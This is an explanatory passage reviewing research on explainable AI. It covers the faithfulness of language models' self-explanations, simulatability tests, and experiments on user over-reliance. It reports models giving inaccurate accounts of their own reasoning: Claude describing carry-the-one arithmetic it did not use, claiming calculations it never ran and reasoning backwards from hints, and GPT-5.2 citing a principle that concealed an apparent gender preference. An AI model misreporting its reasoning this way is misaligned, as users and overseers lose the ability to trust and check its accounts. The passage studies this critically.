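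In a later controlled study, *Toward personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2021) found that students who could open the explanations trusted the hints more, thought them more useful and were more willing to use them again. The effect on learning varied with students' reading proficiency, conscientiousness and "need for cognition", which is roughly how much a person enjoys thinking hard.

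Khosravi, Buckingham Shum and colleagues point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in education* that trust is a common reason for adding explanations to educational software. But a student can trust a hint and still be unable to solve a new problem. From an accurate account of her scores, she can learn that she is working like people who learned less, but not why A cannot be 3. The account can help her learn the algorithm only indirectly, by leading her to apply the constraints herself instead of using the button.

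## Do language models' explanations match how they behave?

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked one of their language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. But the researchers had also traced part of the model's computation and found that it worked differently. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was in the nineties, and the other calculated that its last digit was 5, which together give 95.

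The model's reply could teach a pupil why 36 and 59 make 95, but it is a false account of how the model got that answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations written by people, but developed its own way of doing the sums during training.

One sum cannot show how common such mismatches are, and the same researchers also found a case where the model's explanation matched its computation. The model wrote out its steps for a problem that required the square root of 0.64, and the researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, in its internal computation. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model claimed to have run a calculation, but they found no sign of one. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

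Anyone who wants to contest or correct a model's outputs needs to know how often its explanations of them are accurate. Anthropic's method is too slow to measure this, because it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Even then, the method captures only a fraction of the computation. A quicker approach is to test, without examining the model's internals, whether its explanations help an observer predict what it will do next.

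### Simulatability gain

Suppose an observer knows that a program answered "no" for a man in his forties with chest pain, and has to predict its answer for a man who differs only in being over sixty. If the program's explanation says that the first man's age counted in his favour, she may switch her prediction to "yes". An explanation that states what really drove the first answer should make such predictions more accurate. *Simulatability gain* measures the improvement. If A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ her accuracy with it, then:

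simulatability gain = A₁ − A₀

normalised simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The normalised version divides the gain by the largest possible gain. Mayne and colleagues, who introduced it, found that observers correctly predicted GPT-5.2's answers 72.50 per cent of the time without its explanations and 82.05 per cent of the time with them, a gain of 9.55 percentage points. The largest possible gain was 27.50 points, so the normalised gain is 9.55 / 27.50, or about 0.35. This means the explanations reduced the number of errors observers made by about 35 per cent. A score of 1 would mean that the explanations removed every error, and a negative score would mean that observers did better without them.

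Subtracting A₀ matters because an observer who knows some medicine can often predict a medical program's answers without any explanation. The division makes it easier to compare models that differ in how predictable they already were, but it exaggerates small changes when few errors remain. For example, an observer who improves from 98 to 99 per cent accuracy scores 0.5.

Many earlier tests planted a misleading cue in the question, such as a suggested answer, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned relying on it. Mayne and colleagues point out that newer models increasingly ignore such cues, so these tests have less to detect. A test based on prediction avoids this problem because a model's answers always depend on something.

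### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families: Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Six of the datasets contain records of, for example, heart patients, employees or people in the 1994 US census. The models answered a yes-or-no question about each record, such as whether an employee is likely to leave soon. The two records in a pair differ in at most two features. The seventh dataset contains dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups of people.

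Five language models acted as observers. Each saw the first question, the tested model's answer and the second question. It then predicted the tested model's answer to the second question, both with and without the explanation. Explanations from all 18 tested models improved the predictions. The normalised gain ranged from 11 per cent for the smallest Qwen model to 37 per cent for one of the smaller Gemma models. Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

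These gains could arise even if the explanations were not true of the models, because a sensible paragraph about cardiology might help an observer predict how any competent program would answer. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain.

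In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude's cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. A second question described an employee with more education and a longer time at the company, and the two models gave different answers. All five observers predicted each model's second answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

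This advantage is evidence that a model has some insight into its own answers that an outsider lacks. The Gemma models showed it too, although they write no reasoning trace to draw on in their explanations. But the advantage is small. In the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations removed 35.9 per cent of the observers' errors. Explanations by other models, which had no information about how the original model reached its answer, removed 31.7 per cent, nearly nine-tenths as much.

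Some of that shared benefit probably comes from correcting a bias in the observers. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, the observers wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39 per cent of cases without the explanation and 12 to 20 per cent with it. An explanation may make an answer seem more settled even if it gives the wrong reasons.

### Explanations that misled every observer

All five observers predicted wrongly for about 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations they read, depending on the model. The rate was 15.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen model and 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2. Some of the observers might have been wrong without the explanation too, so these figures are upper limits on how often an explanation misled all five.

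One of these explanations concerns a traffic dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. A preference for sparing women would account for both choices, but GPT-5.2 did not give that reason. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in the same dilemma, which makes it less likely that GPT-5.2's reversal was a fluke.

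Normalised gain averaged 6 per cent on the traffic dilemmas, the lowest of the seven datasets, and 43 per cent on the diabetes records, the highest. Some models' explanations of their choices in the dilemmas did more harm than good, with a gain of −30 per cent for Gemma 3 12B.

In one income question, Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, yet its prediction changed when the researchers varied them. Across the income questions, however, observers were no more likely to be misled by the explanations when race, sex or age changed. They were more likely to be misled when education or occupation changed. In the breast cancer records, a change in radiation therapy raised the rate of misleading explanations by a factor of 1.83. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have difficulty describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

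For a user who sees only one explanation, the model's stated confidence is a weak warning that the explanation may be bad. The simulatability gain was about 12 percentage points when models rated their confidence as high and 4.5 points when they rated it as low, but they gave low ratings in only about 2 per cent of cases. The ratings also did not indicate which answers were correct.

Reading the reasoning trace instead may not help. For the Qwen models, the explanations written for users improved predictions more than the traces did. The traces averaged 722 words, against 135 for the explanations, which may have made the useful parts harder to find. Traces may also reveal less as models improve. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models that are better at predicting text after their initial training also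 reason better without writing anything down.

### Twenty-eight people

The observers in these experiments were all language models, but the explanations are meant for people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4, an older model, would answer yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. A typical question from the collection they used is whether Aristotle used a laptop. The volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote their reasons, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

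The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a normalised gain of only about 5 per cent. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, a difference chance could easily produce. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, which is much harder to put down to chance, though seeing each question for the second time may have made them surer.

The volunteers' written reasons suggest when an explanation helps. One volunteer had to predict GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question about school lunches. GPT-4's explanation mentioned a programme that provides free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and the volunteer used that fact to make the prediction. Another had to predict whether GPT-4 would still think a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 after the follow-up changed the conditions. The explanation did not help because it covered only the case in which "all conditions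 align". Sometimes an explanation led a volunteer to abandon a correct prediction. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

### Why people gained less than machines

Hong and Roth also used two language models as observers. Averaged across follow-up question types and the models that wrote the explanations, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker observer and about 15 for the stronger one. Their questions came from the same collection as the people's, so the kind of task cannot be the whole reason people gained so little.

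The scoring may be part of the reason. The volunteers had to guess every time, but the language models first decided whether they had enough information to infer the answer. On one kind of follow-up, the weaker model scored only 40.5 per cent without an explanation, which is worse than chance, presumably because declining to guess counted as a failure. If so, an explanation that only made it guess more often would have raised its score. On the questions that the volunteers answered, a language model also made the same prediction as they did only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Language models are therefore poor substitutes for people in these experiments, even if they are much cheaper.

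The two studies also set different tasks. Mayne and colleagues mostly compared records that had a fixed list of features, so an explanation that mentioned the right feature was quite informative to the observer. With general knowledge questions, the observer may need a fact that there was no reason to include in the explanation. In an example Mayne and colleagues borrow from earlier work, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the observer has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

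Hong and Roth's results fit this account. The volunteers' accuracy rose most, from 76 to 82 per cent, when the follow-up question supplied relevant facts. It changed by at most two points when language models had written the follow-ups freely. But the volunteers made only 100 predictions for each kind of question, too few to be sure that the kinds differ at all.

Prior knowledge cannot explain the volunteers' result, because they started at 61 per cent and had plenty of room to improve. It may have mattered in Mayne and colleagues' experiments, where the two observers that predicted best without explanations gained about 5 points from them, while the other three gained 11 or 12. A better test would give people the medical records that the language models had, along with explanations by newer models than GPT-4.

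### Three assumptions behind the tests

Even a large gain would show that an explanation is true of the model only if the model's behaviour is a good guide to its reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, identify three assumptions that researchers rely on when they test faithfulness.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. An explanation is therefore unfaithful if it implies different decisions from the ones the model makes. This is the basis for asking observers to predict a model's answers.

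Claude's addition shows that the assumption can fail. Someone who wrongly believed that Claude used the schoolbook method would still predict its answers perfectly as long as it added correctly. Her predictions would be wrong only where one method fails and the other does not, perhaps with much longer numbers. An explanation can therefore have a high simulatability gain and still misdescribe how the model works.

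The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If a program gives two nearly identical patients the same verdict but attributes one to age and the other to cholesterol, at least one explanation is suspect. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, since a proof would require checking a vast number of pairs and a single bad pair is enough to rule it out.

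The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Researchers rely on it when they delete the words an explanation marks as important and check whether the answer changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this assumption, and it may not hold in medicine. For example, a program might consider cholesterol only in patients over forty, so cholesterol's contribution would depend on age.

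They also rule out asking people to rate how faithful an explanation seems. Anyone who could judge that would already understand the model and not need the explanation, so the ratings measure plausibility instead. They don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and some input will always expose a difference between the two. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks or kinds of input. The results by dataset support this, since a model whose explanations are useful for diabetes records may give misleading ones for traffic dilemmas.

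### Objections to the tests

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that none of the three assumptions holds for language models. It challenges the model assumption by pointing out that a language model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice. It challenges the prediction assumption by noting that removing a comma can change a model's answer, so two inputs that look the same to a person may not be similar for the model. It challenges the linearity assumption by citing models that still classify a text as positive or negative after researchers have deleted every word that expresses a sentiment. Such a model may be relying on what it learned in training instead of on the text.

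The first objection is correct that randomness sets a limit, but randomness does not account for most of the remaining errors. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to estimate how well an observer could do by always knowing each model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, that observer would achieve a normalised gain of 77.8 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent for the model's explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0 and 34.9 per cent.

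The second objection is more serious for tests that insert random words than for Mayne and colleagues' experiments, in which almost all the questions about records came from existing datasets and followed a fixed template. When they reworded the instructions to Qwen3-32B in three ways, the normalised gain stayed between 26 and 30 per cent. That is reassuring, but they tested this on only one model and three datasets.

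On the third objection, Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the failure they describe can be evidence about the explanation. If a model says that certain words decided its answer, and deleting them leaves the answer unchanged, the explanation is probably false. The objection is stronger when deletion produces a text so odd that the model refuses to answer or behaves unusually, because the test then reveals little about its normal behaviour.

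### Explanations that people can act on

Because of these difficulties, Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to judge explanations by their *actionability* as well as their faithfulness. Actionability is how much an explanation helps people make better-informed decisions and act effectively. Southwick had proposed a similar standard for expert systems in 1991. Herrewijnen and colleagues keep faithfulness as a standard because, they argue, people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But a faithful one may be too technical to act on, like the log of several hundred pages.

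The paper, an opinion piece, suggests that a language model could put the output of a technical explainable AI method into ordinary language, with a further step to check that the model has not added or dropped any causes. It also suggests that a medical model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. To evaluate such uses, researchers would measure whether people's decisions improve, not only whether they like what they read. The paper reports no such experiment.

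Arguments for and against a diagnosis only have to be true of the patient, unlike a plain-language version of a technical explanation, which has to be true of the system. A doctor can check these arguments against the patient's test results. She can therefore safely act on an unfaithful explanation, provided that she treats it as a medical argument and does not conclude from it that the program will reason the same way about her next patient.

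### A result that would settle the question

The most useful experiment would have people predict a model's answers after reading that model's own explanation, another model's explanation of the same answer, or no explanation. Mayne and colleagues have already made this comparison with language models as the predictors. The design would need to change for people because the advantage of a model's own explanations is so small. In the GPT-5 family, it is 4.3 points of normalised gain, or about one more correct prediction in every hundred, which a study the size of Hong and Roth's could not detect.

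The researchers could make the difference easier to detect by choosing cases in which the stated reason and a plausible rival lead to different predictions. Swapping the genders in the traffic dilemma does this, since a rule against active measures and a preference for sparing women then favour different choices. If, across hundreds of such cases, people predicted the model's answers clearly better with its own explanations than with another model's, its explanations would contain some truth about what drives its answers. If both sets of explanations helped equally, the benefit would come from general knowledge of the subject.

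That experiment would still not reveal a mismatch like the one in Claude's addition, where the false account predicts the right answers. To find those, researchers have to change the model's internal computation. Anthropic's team asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, so identifying the state had helped produce the answer. If similar changes to the internal representations of models' stated reasons usually altered their answers, across many subjects and thousands of questions, most of their explanations could qualify under the true-account view. If the answers usually stayed the same, those explanations would not qualify, however well they helped people predict what the models would do.

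## Do explanations help users judge a system's answers?

An explanation, faithful or not, might help a doctor see that the heart program's verdict is wrong. It might also lead her to accept a wrong verdict she would otherwise have questioned, which researchers call *over-reliance*. Most evaluations of XAI don't measure which happens more often. To do so, researchers have to give people right and wrong answers, with and without explanations, and count how many of each people accept.

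### What researchers measure

*Measures for explainable AI* (2023), by Robert Hoffman and colleagues, collects instruments for evaluating explanations of an AI system. A researcher who chooses one has already partly decided what counts as an explanation.

Researchers use the *goodness checklist* to judge an explanation on its own merits, without involving users, although Hoffman and colleagues hold the joint view. A researcher who did not build the system ticks yes or no beside seven statements, such as that the explanation is sufficiently detailed. Other statements, including "helps me understand" and "is satisfying", describe the researcher's own reaction.

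None of the seven statements in the checklist covers whether the explanation is true of the system, so a clear, detailed but false explanation could satisfy all of them. Yet in a talk, Hoffman (2019) listed "veridicality or fidelity" first among the criteria for a good explanation that he had found in the literature.

Users fill in the *satisfaction scale* after working with the system. They rate seven very similar statements from 1 to 5, and the total represents how well they feel they understand. This suits the pragmatic view, at least the version in which the person asking decides whether the answer was good. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that users' feeling of understanding can be mistaken.

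Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale has a related problem. One of its eight statements is "I can count on it to be correct all the time", and nobody should agree with that about a program that makes mistakes. They want explanations to produce justified trust and justified mistrust, but a higher score shows only that people trust the program more. They also offer a short checklist where users mark why they asked for an explanation, such as being surprised by the system. The checklist is closer to the joint view, since the system could use the answers to choose its next response.

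Tests of *mental models* measure understanding more directly. A user might predict what the system will do, draw a diagram of how it works, look for mistakes in a faulty explanation, or explain the system in her own words. Researchers can break her explanation into claims and compare them with an expert's. In the paper's example, an expert's explanation of a car's cruise control contains ten concepts, seven relations between them and six complete claims. A user who reproduced three of the claims would score 50 per cent for completeness. This score weights every claim equally, so a patient could score well on an account of the heart program while omitting the part about being over forty.

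Joint performance is a measure of results, such as how many patients the doctor and the program diagnose correctly between them. Like the tutor's standard, it depends on what people can do, but people can perform well without understanding the system. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment by Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well but understood it poorly. They also cite a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behavior better, and recommend using several measures together.

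### The self-explanation scorecard

Some of the same researchers also devised a scorecard for the help that a system gives users in working things out for themselves. The 2021 version, described by Mueller and colleagues, has eight levels. Applied to the heart program, they might look like this:

| Level | What the program would offer the doctor |
|---|---|
| 1. Null | The verdict alone |
| 2. Features | A list of the readings it used, with age highlighted |
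| 3. Successes | Earlier patients it diagnosed correctly |
| 4. Mechanisms | A general description of how it works |
| 5. AI reasoning | The rule or weights behind this verdict |
| 6. Failures | Earlier patients it got wrong |
| 7. Comparisons | This man beside an otherwise identical man of 39 whom it cleared |
| 8. Diagnoses of failures | Why it got those patients wrong, or a way for her to provoke mistakes and work out the cause |

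The order reflects the complexity of the reasoning that each kind of material supports. Mueller and colleagues do not claim that a higher level always works better. Failures rank above successes because they show where the program stops being reliable, which a doctor cannot learn from correct diagnoses alone.

*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) revises the scorecard by dropping the general description of mechanisms and adding two levels at the top, one for systems that let users explore what would change an output and one for systems that also improve in response to users' feedback. Three researchers used the revised scorecard to score 34 published systems. The most common scores among systems that classify things or support decisions were features alone and exploration. Two of the raters initially agreed only about half the time, but they reached full agreement after discussing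 the cases and rewriting some definitions.

A high score shows that a system offers useful material, but not that anyone has learned from it. One system reached the exploration level by displaying counterfactuals it generated itself, although users could not pose their own. The researchers leave it to later experiments to test whether people form better mental models at the higher levels.

### How few papers test explanations on people

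Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had a title or abstract containing phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The team read these and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the original set, had tested an explanation method on people.

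The true share is almost certainly higher. The search required "human" or "user" to come just before one of a few words, such as "test", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" was not among them, so the search would miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study with 50 participants". Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would bring the figure to only 7 per cent. The revision of the scorecard found experiments with people in 11 of 165 reports (also about 7 per cent). A survey by Nauta and colleagues found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences had evaluated their methods with users. The figure depends on which papers one counts, but in all three surveys most of the work had not been tested with people.

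Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Suh and colleagues describe evaluations that essentially asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no. Others compared the method's explanations with obviously worse ones, such as explanations with grammatical errors. A method could pass either test without helping anyone notice a wrong answer.

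### Earlier experiments on decisions

By 2020 several experiments had reported that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the system in these experiments was much more accurate than the people. In a study of fake hotel reviews by Vivian Lai and colleagues, for example, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the system 87 per cent, and people using the system 75 per cent. Anything that made people agree with the system more often would have improved their results, whether or not they learned to recognise its mistakes.

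Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the system were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the system's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the recommendation, according to LIME. For the logic questions, it was a short argument for the recommended answer, adapted from a test preparation book or written by one of the researchers.

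On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the system 84 per cent. Together they were right 89 per cent of the time when people saw the system's confidence, and 88 per cent when people also saw an explanation. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people did slightly better with explanations even when the system was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were easy to spot.

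The highlighting was meant to show what had influenced the system, while the arguments about logic questions dealt only with the questions. Both made people more likely to agree with wrong answers, so an explanation can evidently have this effect even when it is about the system's own workings.

The team also tried explaining the two most likely answers instead of one. In an adaptive version, the system explained two answers only when its confidence was low. People then agreed with its uncertain recommendations less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. On a logic question with four options, a person who rejects the system's choice still has to find the right one.

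Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether researchers could evaluate explanations with easier measures instead of measuring people's decisions. Participants saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI's judgments of whether the fat content exceeded a certain level. Some explanations listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and others showed four meals it had classed as similar. In one experiment participants predicted the AI's judgment, and in the other they judged the fat content themselves.

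People preferred and trusted the similar meals when predicting the AI's answers, but the lists of ingredients when making their own decisions. Even when making their own decisions, they recognised the AI's errors better with the similar meals. In one case, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and people could discover the mistake by comparing the pictures. If researchers had asked only which explanation people trusted more when deciding, they would have chosen the lists of ingredients, even though these helped people less in recognising errors.

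Buçinca and colleagues suggest that prediction tasks make people attend to explanations they might ignore when making a decision. Better predictions of a model's behaviour are therefore weak evidence that doctors will catch more of its mistakes.

### Explanations without content

People may also respond to being given a reason, regardless of its content. "The program flagged you because your readings met its criteria" sounds like an explanation but adds nothing to the verdict. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) cites a 2019 conference paper on how such "placebic" explanations affect trust in intelligent systems. They can serve as a control, like sugar pills in a drug trial. If people accept as many wrong answers with an empty explanation as with a real one, the content of the real one is not what persuaded them.

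False explanations can also increase trust more than empty ones. Buçinca and colleagues describe an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani in which people trusted the same biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid its bias. Without a placebo condition, a rise in acceptance could come from the reasons, their length, or the impression that a system able to give reasons must know what it is doing. None of the language-model experiments described next included a placebo condition.

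### Language models

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, even when users don't ask. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied these reasons, which support an answer rather than describe how the model arrived at it. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. The participants treated contradictions as a warning sign and looked for sources they could check.

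In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions with help from an invented model called Theta. The researchers had prepared its responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, so they could control whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Explanations made people more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers. Links increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones.

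Either addition made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. That is a problem when the answer is wrong, since a follow-up question is one way a user might have discovered the mistake.

When an explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself, people relied on the answer less than when they saw a consistent explanation or none. This suggests that at least some people read the reasons and use them. However, only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. These arose naturally in the models' responses and were not added at random, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

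Part of the trouble may be that a model can sound just as sure when it is likely to be wrong as when it is likely to be right. Mark Steyvers and colleagues report in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) that people overestimate language models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. They compared people's confidence in an answer with the model's own confidence, using two measures. *Calibration* is good if answers given 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time, and *discrimination* is good if right answers get more confidence than wrong ones.

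People did worse than the models on both measures, but the gaps narrowed for all three models when the researchers selected explanations to match the model's confidence in each answer. They applied this selection rule to responses they had already collected, so it still needs to be tested with people using such a system. The benefit also depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to whether its answers are right. If the heart program were confidently wrong about a patient, an explanation that accurately conveyed its confidence would mislead the doctor.

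### Five ways to present an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation using problems that people could follow but mostly could not solve. They asked high school graduates to judge a model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned an extra 25 cents for each correct judgment.

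The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the question and the answer, which came from the language model DeepSeek R1. Another also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of it. The fourth group read an argument that the answer was correct, and the fifth read arguments both for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered, so they are about the problem and don't record R1's reasoning.

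The results include two figures for each group. *Recall* is the share of right answers that people accepted. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that were right. Because there were equal numbers of right and wrong answers, these two figures determine how many wrong answers people accepted:

share of wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

The group that saw reasoning traces had a recall of 76.0 per cent and a precision of 57.9 per cent. This means that for every 100 right answers, they accepted 76. Those 76 were 57.9 per cent of everything they accepted, so they accepted about 131 answers in total, of which about 55 were wrong. The same calculation for every group gives the third column of this table. The last column shows the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which Palod and colleagues call *false trust*.

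| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 8 points | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 13 points | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 points | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points | 40.9% |

The paper also reports the share of wrong answers accepted directly, and those figures are within about a point of the calculated ones.

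Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative". In their results, however, false trust was highest when participants saw only the answer, which contradicts their claim in the introduction that both kinds of explanation increased false trust compared with the answer alone. In a footnote, they attribute this result to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones without help. If so, the explanations must have helped them somewhat in telling the two apart.

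False trust fell because people who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than those who saw only the answer, but about as many wrong ones. Wrong answers therefore made up a smaller share of the answers they accepted. The proportion of all wrong answers that people accept is a better measure of whether explanations cause over-reliance. By that measure, one-sided arguments did worst and arguments both for and against an answer did best.

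The paper also describes showing arguments for and against an answer as the only condition that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw traces did equally well. In both groups, the share of right answers accepted was 21 points higher than the share of wrong answers accepted, and people judged 60.4 per cent of answers correctly. Those who saw traces were more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

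Whether traces or arguments for and against are preferable depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose it were right nine times in ten and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. People who saw traces would judge about 73 per cent of answers correctly, and those who saw arguments for and against about 66 per cent. Someone who accepted every answer would be right 90 per cent of the time. The extra doubt would be worthwhile only if missing an error did far more damage than rejecting a right answer, as it might in a hospital.

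### What 25 people in each group can show

The 25 people in each group judged four wrong answers each, making 100 judgments per group. If every judgment were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 14 percentage points either way. People accepted 53 per cent of wrong answers when they saw the answer alone and 47 per cent when they saw arguments for and against, a six-point difference that is well within that margin. The largest difference between any two groups, 11 points between one-sided arguments and arguments for and against, is also within it.

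The real margins are probably wider, because one trusting person may accept all four wrong answers and half of the problems were the same for everybody. The main text reports no significance tests. To detect a seven-point fall reliably, the researchers would have needed roughly 800 judgments of wrong answers in each condition, or about 200 people instead of 25.

The best-supported effects are increases in users' acceptance of right answers, by about 15 points with traces and 14 with one-sided arguments. Both differences are just outside the margin of error, but with several groups to compare, one or two such results could arise by chance. The experiment therefore leaves open whether giving users arguments both for and against an answer is a real improvement or makes no difference to over-reliance.

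A clearer problem is that participants thought they had learned most about R1's reasoning from one-sided arguments written by a different model. After each answer, the researchers asked them whether the explanation had helped them understand how R1 reached it. Participants said yes to 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5 per cent of the reasoning traces. The model that wrote the arguments had not produced the answers and had been instructed to explain why they were correct.

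A feeling of having understood was not a good guide to whether an answer was correct either. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly, compared with 36 per cent and 67 per cent when they found it unhelpful. The researchers did not control which traces people found helpful, so this does not prove that helpfulness caused the errors. But satisfaction scores would have been highest where people's judgment was worse.

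### Persuasive and informative explanations

Informative explanations widen the gap between how often users accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, while explanations that only persuade raise both rates by similar amounts. For example, doctors might accept 70 per cent of the heart program's right verdicts and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. If an explanation raises these figures to 80 and 60, the doctors trust the program more but are no better at judging its verdicts. If the figures become 75 and 40 instead, the explanation has helped them tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

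Explanations can help users judge a system's answers only if those for wrong answers tend to differ noticeably from those for right ones. In their experiment, Bansal and colleagues deliberately wrote the arguments for wrong options in the same concise tone as the arguments for right ones, leaving few clues except in the logic itself. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the contradictions were a clue that people could see without knowing the answer. Links let people look for clues outside the text, and wording that reflects the model's confidence is a deliberate clue. Training a model to produce reasons that people find convincing could remove such clues if it made the reasons for wrong answers sound as good as those for right ones.

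Arguments against an answer are informative on the same condition. In an example from Palod and colleagues, the model solves an integral correctly. The argument against its answer is a list of mistakes that somebody might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, with no claim that the solution contains any of them. Much the same objections could accompany a wrong solution. If most objections were like that, they would work as a general warning, and a sentence telling people that the model is often wrong might be just as useful.

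An experiment could settle whether the content of the arguments informs people. Some participants would see the real arguments, others an empty explanation or a general warning of the same length, and others only the model's confidence, since Bansal and colleagues found that explanations had no measurable benefit beyond showing confidence. If the real arguments widened the gap between participants' acceptance of right and wrong answers more than any of the alternatives did, their content would have informed people. Participants would also need to be able to give their own answer after rejecting the model's, because a doctor who correctly doubts a diagnosis of heart disease still has to find out what is causing the pain.

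## Does a conversation explain better than a fixed text?

A fair comparison of conversation and fixed text would give one group a conversation and another a text with the same information, then have both groups take a test without help. Most experiments fall short of this, usually because the people who converse also receive more information.

### Asking a loan program for its reasons

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone. They could then change their answers after seeing advice from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time.

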